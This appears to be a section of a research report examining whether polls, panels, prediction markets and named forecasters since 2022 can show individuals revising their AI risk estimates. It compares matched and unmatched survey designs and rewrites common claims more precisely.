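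### Why market prices are harder to interpret

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. People commonly read a price of 10 cents for a share that pays $1 as a 10% probability. Metaculus explains that its users submit probabilities directly, while traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high. The price therefore depends on how much each person trades as well as what they believe.

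A simple model shows the effect of money. Suppose that each trader has wealth *w*, believes the event has probability *q*, and tries to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a standard way to describe someone who avoids risking everything. At price *p*, that trader wants to hold

*w*(*q* − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

shares, where a negative number means betting against the event. Every bet needs someone on the other side, so these holdings must add up to zero. Solving for the price gives

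*p* = Σ*wq* / Σ*w*

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If traders with $800 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and others with $200 put it at 30%, the price is 10 cents. If the second group had brought $800 instead, the price would be 17.5 cents, even though the people and their beliefs are the same.

Real traders don't all follow this model, but a change in price alone still doesn't show whether they changed their minds. A price can rise because existing traders became more worried, because worried people joined, or because a worried trader deposited more money. It can also stay the same while many traders change their minds in opposite directions. Trading volume doesn't show how many people changed their minds either, since one person can trade many times and someone who has changed their mind may not trade at all.

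Markets on human extinction have a further problem, because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened. Someone who becomes convinced that extinction is likely has little financial reason to buy, so the price may not reflect a real change in belief.

Account records would help, because they show who traded and at what price, but a sale doesn't necessarily mean the seller's belief changed. Someone who bought at 10 cents and sold at 18 might have thought the risk was 15% all along and sold because the price had risen above that. The evidence is clearer when a person bets on the event at a price of 12 cents and later bets against it when the price is 8 cents. If both trades were attempts to profit from the person's own beliefs, their estimate must have fallen from above 12% to below 8%.

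## Judging which sources since 2022 can show individual updating

To show that people revised their AI risk estimates, a source has to link each person's answers to the same risk question at two dates. Expert surveys and forecasting platforms mostly fail some part of this test. Journalists also cite public opinion polls, which often repeat their questions but usually measure feelings. They cite forecasts by well-known individuals too, who have documented real changes of mind, though mostly about timelines.

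### What the polls measure

Pew Research Center (2026), YouGov (2025) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) provide three American survey series that cover most of the period since 2022.

| Pollster | Who answers | Answer tracked | Share giving that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Members of a standing panel | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
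| YouGov | A new sample of registered volunteers each time | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 36% in late 2024, 37% in March 2025, 43% in June 2025 |
| Gallup | Members of the Gallup Panel | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |

None of these questions asks for a probability. Pew's question compares excitement with concern, so a person whose excitement fades can join the "more concerned" group without becoming more worried. YouGov's is closer to AI risk, but one person may be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction while another puts the chance at 20% and has decided not to worry. Either person could change their level of concern without changing their estimate.

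Survey questions about likelihood and priorities can give different impressions. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. "Likely" also isn't a probability estimate, since one voter may mean 30% and another 90%.

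### Pew's standing panel

Pew recruits members of its American Trends Panel from random samples of home addresses and surveys them repeatedly. It has asked its question about AI in the same words since December 2022. In 2021, when 37% answered "more concerned", the question began with a short explanation of AI.

The largest change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the "more concerned" share rose by 14 points. Many of the same people must have answered both surveys. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports that 11,201 adults took part in August. Pew Research Center (2023) counted 11,944 active panel members late that year, out of 30,859 who had ever joined. If the panel was roughly the same size in August, about 94% of its members answered, including nearly everyone who had taken the December survey and was still a member.

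Turnover in the sample could explain the 14-point rise only if it was very high. If joiners had been 30 points more likely than leavers to be mainly concerned, nearly half the sample would have had to be new (14 / 30 = 47%). The population can't have changed that fast either, because people turning 18, deaths and migration replace only 1% or 2% of American adults in eight months. Most of the authors at an AI conference, however, can be new after a few years.

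Allowing for this replacement and for sampling error, Pew's totals are enough to show that at least a tenth of individual adults became more concerned than excited. But the totals don't show how many people moved in each direction. Even in a completely fixed population, between 14% and 90% of adults could have moved into or out of the "more concerned" group.

#### Linking the public files

Researchers could probably replace that range with a count. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets* lists public files for surveys whose dates match four of the AI readings (November 2021, December 2022, August 2023 and August 2024). Pew Research Center's *Codebook and instructions for working with American Trends Panel data* (2018) describes an identifier, QKEY, that links a member's answers across waves. An analyst could use it to build a turnover table for the eight months after ChatGPT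 became popular, without new interviews.

Nobody appears to have published such a table. Anyone building one would first need to check that the newer files still contain the identifier and the AI question, because the codebook's guidance dates from 2019. Pew also warns that most of its weights are for single waves, so an analysis of people who answered twice would need its own weights.

The context of the question also changed. Pew lists its December 2022 and August 2024 surveys under AI, but its August 2023 survey under spirituality. Questions about AI earlier in the survey could have affected answers in some waves and not others. This is unlikely to explain the rise, though, because the share was still 51% when Pew asked the question in an AI survey again in August 2024.

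#### What the stable total hides

Pew's overall figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows large changes by age:

| Age | August 2023 | June 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | −2 |

If these age groups make up roughly 20%, 34%, 24% and 22% of adults, the shifts add up to about 7% of the adult population, even though they cancel out in the total. The true gross change is probably much larger, because people within each group can also move in opposite directions.

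Ageing explains only a little of this. In three years, a fifth of the 50–64 group turned 65 and people who had been 47 to 49 took their place. If nobody had changed their mind and the newcomers had matched the 48% of their old age group, the group's figure would have fallen by about two points, not 12. Most of the fall must therefore come from changed views or from a change in who answered. The linked files would help tell these apart if Pew released the 2026 data with the same identifiers.

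### YouGov, Gallup and AIMS

Concern about AI ending the human race fell by ten points in YouGov polls between April 2023 and late 2024, while Pew's measure of general concern stayed almost level after its rise. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned in April, and a YouGov poll of 1,989 adults that November found 43%. MarketingProfs reports 36% for a YouGov poll in late 2024. A journalist could give conflicting accounts of the public's mood depending on which series they used.

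The increase from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025 is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference was just under six points, which the six-point rise barely exceeds.

YouGov's volunteers may also differ from other adults in ways that weighting can't correct. The company weights its samples by party, using the answer each person gave around November 2024, not their latest one. This prevents a later change of party from distorting the weights, as in the Xbox study. It also shows that YouGov keeps its members' earlier answers, so it could find those who have answered the extinction question more than once and publish their individual changes.

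Gallup's figures for young adults support Pew's. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. About a twelfth of this age group is replaced each year. Even if nobody who turned 30 had held this view and every new 18-year-old did, the share would have risen by only about eight points between 2025 and 2026, but Gallup found a rise of 11. Unless the sample was unrepresentative, some young adults changed their answer, though Gallup doesn't report how many.

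The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, which covers attitudes towards AI and the possibility that it could have feelings, can't show individual change. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes nationally representative samples of American adults in 2021 and 2023. The organisers excluded anyone who had taken an earlier wave, so there are no matched respondents. The exclusion does prevent earlier participation from influencing anyone's answers. Sentience Institute has continued the project since, but under this rule further waves would only add separate samples.

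### "Two-wave" studies without matched respondents

Papers often call a repeated cross-section a two-wave study, so readers may assume that the researchers interviewed the same people twice. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022 with 1,488 in the summer of 2023. Averaged over several kinds of decision, the share who found the use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. The survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region in both waves, and the researchers analysed the waves as two separate samples. The study is evidence that acceptance fell in the population, but it did not measure AI risk estimates or how many people changed their minds.

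In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, and found growing support for regulating AI. They describe the survey as capturing "attitudinal changes", but the two samples were independent, so they can't show whether individual officials changed their views. The party mix can't explain the growth, because Republicans, who were less supportive of regulation, rose from 55% of the first sample to 59% of the second, which should have lowered overall support.

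The British government's tracker of attitudes to data and AI has the same limitation. *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom*, which compares the tracker's 2022 and 2023 waves, notes that the two had different participants.

### Panels that did re-ask the same people

The clearest recent example of a matched public survey on AI is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, a retention rate of 93%. The centre published the change between the full samples alongside the average change in each person's own answer:

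| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change between full samples | Average individual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 points (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 points (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 points (+9.0 to +16.1) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. Matching narrowed them by about a quarter. Opposition to data centres rose just as much among people who answered twice, which confirmed that turnover didn't cause the rise. Neither method found a clear change on AI's overall impact.

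#### Estimating gross change from the margins

Annenberg doesn't report how many people switched, but its margins of error allow a rough estimate. For a yes-or-no answer, the variance of the individual changes is the share of people who switched minus the square of the net change. Weighting makes the 1,241 matched respondents about as informative as an unweighted sample of 743, if the survey's overall design effect of 1.67 applies to them. A margin of ±3.7 points on the net change then implies that about 26% of respondents moved into or out of the group expecting a negative impact. The net change was close to zero, with slightly more people leaving that group than joining it.

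The same calculation gives almost the same amount of switching on data centres, but about 19% of respondents became opponents and only 7% stopped opposing.

Much of the switching in answers about AI's impact may be noise. Respondents' answers to that question had a correlation of 0.64 over about four months, low enough that both guessing and real changes of opinion could have contributed. A third interview would let analysts test whether the changes last. It would also show how the same people responded to the surge of attention to AI risk in September 2026, which came after both waves.

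Matching respondents matters within groups too, as Annenberg's results by AI use show. The share expecting a negative impact rose from 46% to 54% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, but fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users. These changes could reflect people moving between groups, since the number of non-users grew from 195 to 253. If some light users with negative views stopped using AI, they would have raised the non-users' figure and lowered the light users' without changing their opinion.

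#### A matched estimate of extinction risk

Annenberg asked about AI's impact but not about catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a much smaller survey, in which people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 were asked before and after it for a probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then answered questions and counterarguments. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the organisers could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

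The mean estimate among the 89, calculated from the midpoint of each answer range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Random variation should produce about as many moves up as down, so the imbalance is strong evidence that some attendees reported higher estimates because of the event.

Those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but that is too few to show a trend.

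The organisers acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no later survey, so it isn't clear whether the changes lasted even a week. Forty people answered only the first survey, so the share of the original 129 who raised their estimate could be anywhere from 22% to 53%. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so the results don't show how other people would respond to the same arguments. They also don't show how anyone's views changed between 2022 and 2026.

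### Named people who publish their revisions

When a forecaster publishes a probability or a date under their own name and later publishes another, turnover among respondents can't explain the difference. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, collects such records. The company chose people who had published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals and similar definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its chart covers 13 individuals, including the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and the combined forecasts of Metaculus and of FutureSearch.

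FutureSearch found that most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who published a revision between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

These comparisons are less exact than those in a survey with fixed wording. FutureSearch admits that its common definition fits some forecasters only loosely, and it rounds the forecasts to four points in time. A person who switched definitions of AGI might appear to have changed their mind. Metaculus's line on the chart could also have moved because different users were forecasting.

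#### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, keeps a more detailed record. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in spring that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

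A much larger revision followed in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest of the group, had given only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029, which means all six authors moved to earlier dates.

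They also explained why. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's help. The forecasters calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even in their most aggressive model, the probability of reaching that level by that month was less than 4%. This explanation is better evidence of updating than two numbers in a panel would be, because it identifies the new information and shows that the forecasters hadn't expected it.

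However, the publication date isn't necessarily the date of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many people who revised their timelines after the METR report should have done so months earlier. Some of them may have changed their minds privately before they published.

#### Why these records give no rate

A list of published revisions can't show what share of forecasters changed their minds, because people who haven't changed have less reason to publish. Suppose 1,000 people follow AI closely. In one quarter, 100 of them shorten their timelines, 50 lengthen them and 850 keep them the same. If 30% of the first group publish their forecasts, 10% of the second and 2% of the third, readers see 30 shorter timelines, five longer ones and 17 unchanged. Of those who published, 58% shortened their timelines, compared with 10% of the whole group.

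The same problem affects FutureSearch's finding about early 2026. It covers only people who updated, so it leaves out those who looked at the evidence and kept their old forecast. The sample is also selected for prominence, and people often become well known for holding strong views about AI. The AI Futures Project's six authors work together and use the same model and evidence, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to six independent ones.

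Mowshowitz's round-up includes sceptics as well as people who shortened their timelines, which makes it more balanced than a list of revisions in one direction. But he chose whom to include, and adding more names wouldn't make the collection a random sample. To estimate how often forecasters update, researchers would have to choose the forecasters in advance and ask all of them at fixed dates whether their views had changed.

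#### Timelines are not risk estimates

Most of these published revisions concern when advanced AI will arrive, and an arrival date can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. This is true even for Lifland and colleagues, who consider AI development dangerously fast and call for a pause.

Mowshowitz reports one forecast closer to AI risk. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 of a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. To measure how much Christiano's view had changed, an analyst would need an earlier estimate from him of the same event, over a similar period and under the same assumptions. Forecasters could make such comparisons much easier by stating the event, period and assumptions whenever they publish a risk estimate.

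### The main sources compared

The table judges each source by what its organisers have published. "Risk question" means one that asks for the probability of a catastrophe.

| Source | Same people re-asked | Risk question repeated unchanged | Individual data available | Main threat | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | A few, by chance | Yes, but some earlier questions changed | Anonymised answers without links between waves | Different researchers in each wave | Fewer respondents gave high estimates of an extremely bad outcome in 2023 than in 2022 |
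| LEAP | Yes | Not yet | Average and grouped individual changes | Influence of earlier waves and shared reasoning | Matched experts came to expect a larger impact from AI, on average |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Some | No published repeat after 2022 | Held by the organisers | Too few matched respondents | Participants held particular risk estimates in October 2022 |
| *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* | Yes | Yes | Group results | 22 people chosen for their opposing views | Neither side moved substantially towards the other |
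| Community surveys | Some | Varies | Rarely linked | Respondents select themselves | The average among those who answered moved |
| Metaculus | Some | Yes, on a question whose terms stay fixed | On request | Newest forecasts dominate the total | The combined forecast moved |
| Prediction markets | Some | Yes, for a contract whose terms stay fixed | Trades, where the market releases them | Prices depend on money as well as belief | The price moved |
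| Pew Research Center | Yes | No, asks about concern | Public files up to August 2024 | Concern is not a probability | At least a tenth of adults became more concerned than excited by August 2023 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Yes | No, asks about AI's impact | Average individual changes | Only two waves, about four months apart | Expectations of harm showed no clear net change in early 2026 |
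| YouGov | Not by design | No, asks about concern | Held by the company | New samples of volunteers | Concern about extinction fell after April 2023 and had partly recovered by June 2025 |
| Gallup | Not reported | No, asks about harm and good | Totals only | Unknown overlap between waves | Young adults' views became more negative in 2026 |
| AIMS | No | No, asks about wider attitudes | No links possible | Separate samples | The population's average attitude moved |
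| Harvard event | Yes | Yes | Counts of moves up and down | Self-selected audience and social pressure | More attendees raised their estimates than lowered them that evening |
| Named forecasters | Yes | Rarely, mostly timelines | Public | People choose whether to publish | Particular people revised particular forecasts |

Only *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and the Harvard survey combine matched respondents with an unchanged risk question. Together they cover 111 people, and both measured how those people responded to organised arguments, not how opinions ordinarily change over several years. Pew's files offer the best chance of learning more about the public without new interviews, and a second round of LEAP's catastrophe question could provide more evidence about experts.

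### Three claims rewritten

"Experts became less worried" usually rests on ESPAI, where the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell. Some readers might add the more recent finding in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential risk wasn't among AI researchers' ten most common concerns. But that finding comes from the London survey, which isn't comparable with ESPAI. A more accurate version of the claim is:

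In ESPAI's 2023 sample, 38% of AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 48% of a different sample in 2022. Average answers to the direct extinction questions barely changed.

"Forecasters updated" could describe a panel, a platform or a few individuals, so the claim should name the group and what it was forecasting. Two versions have good support:

> Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the LEAP experts who answered both times raised their forecasts of the size of AI's impact, on average.

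> In November 2026, the six authors of the AI Futures Project's update moved their forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher to earlier dates.

Neither shows that forecasters in general raised their AI risk estimates. The public Metaculus graph can show that the combined forecast moved, but showing that individual forecasters changed their estimates requires checking their histories.

"The public woke up to the risk" is the hardest claim to rescue, because it combines a change in opinion with an explanation for it. Research!America makes a similar claim about its polls from 2023 to 2026, in which a growing share of Americans called AI a risk, and links the trend to a better-informed public. Rising percentages don't show that information caused the change, or how many people changed their answer. Pew's figures support a narrower statement:

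In December 2022, 38% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share rose to 52% in August 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026. At least a tenth of adults moved into that group during the first eight months.

This version doesn't mention extinction, because on that question YouGov found slightly less concern in June 2025 than in April 2023.
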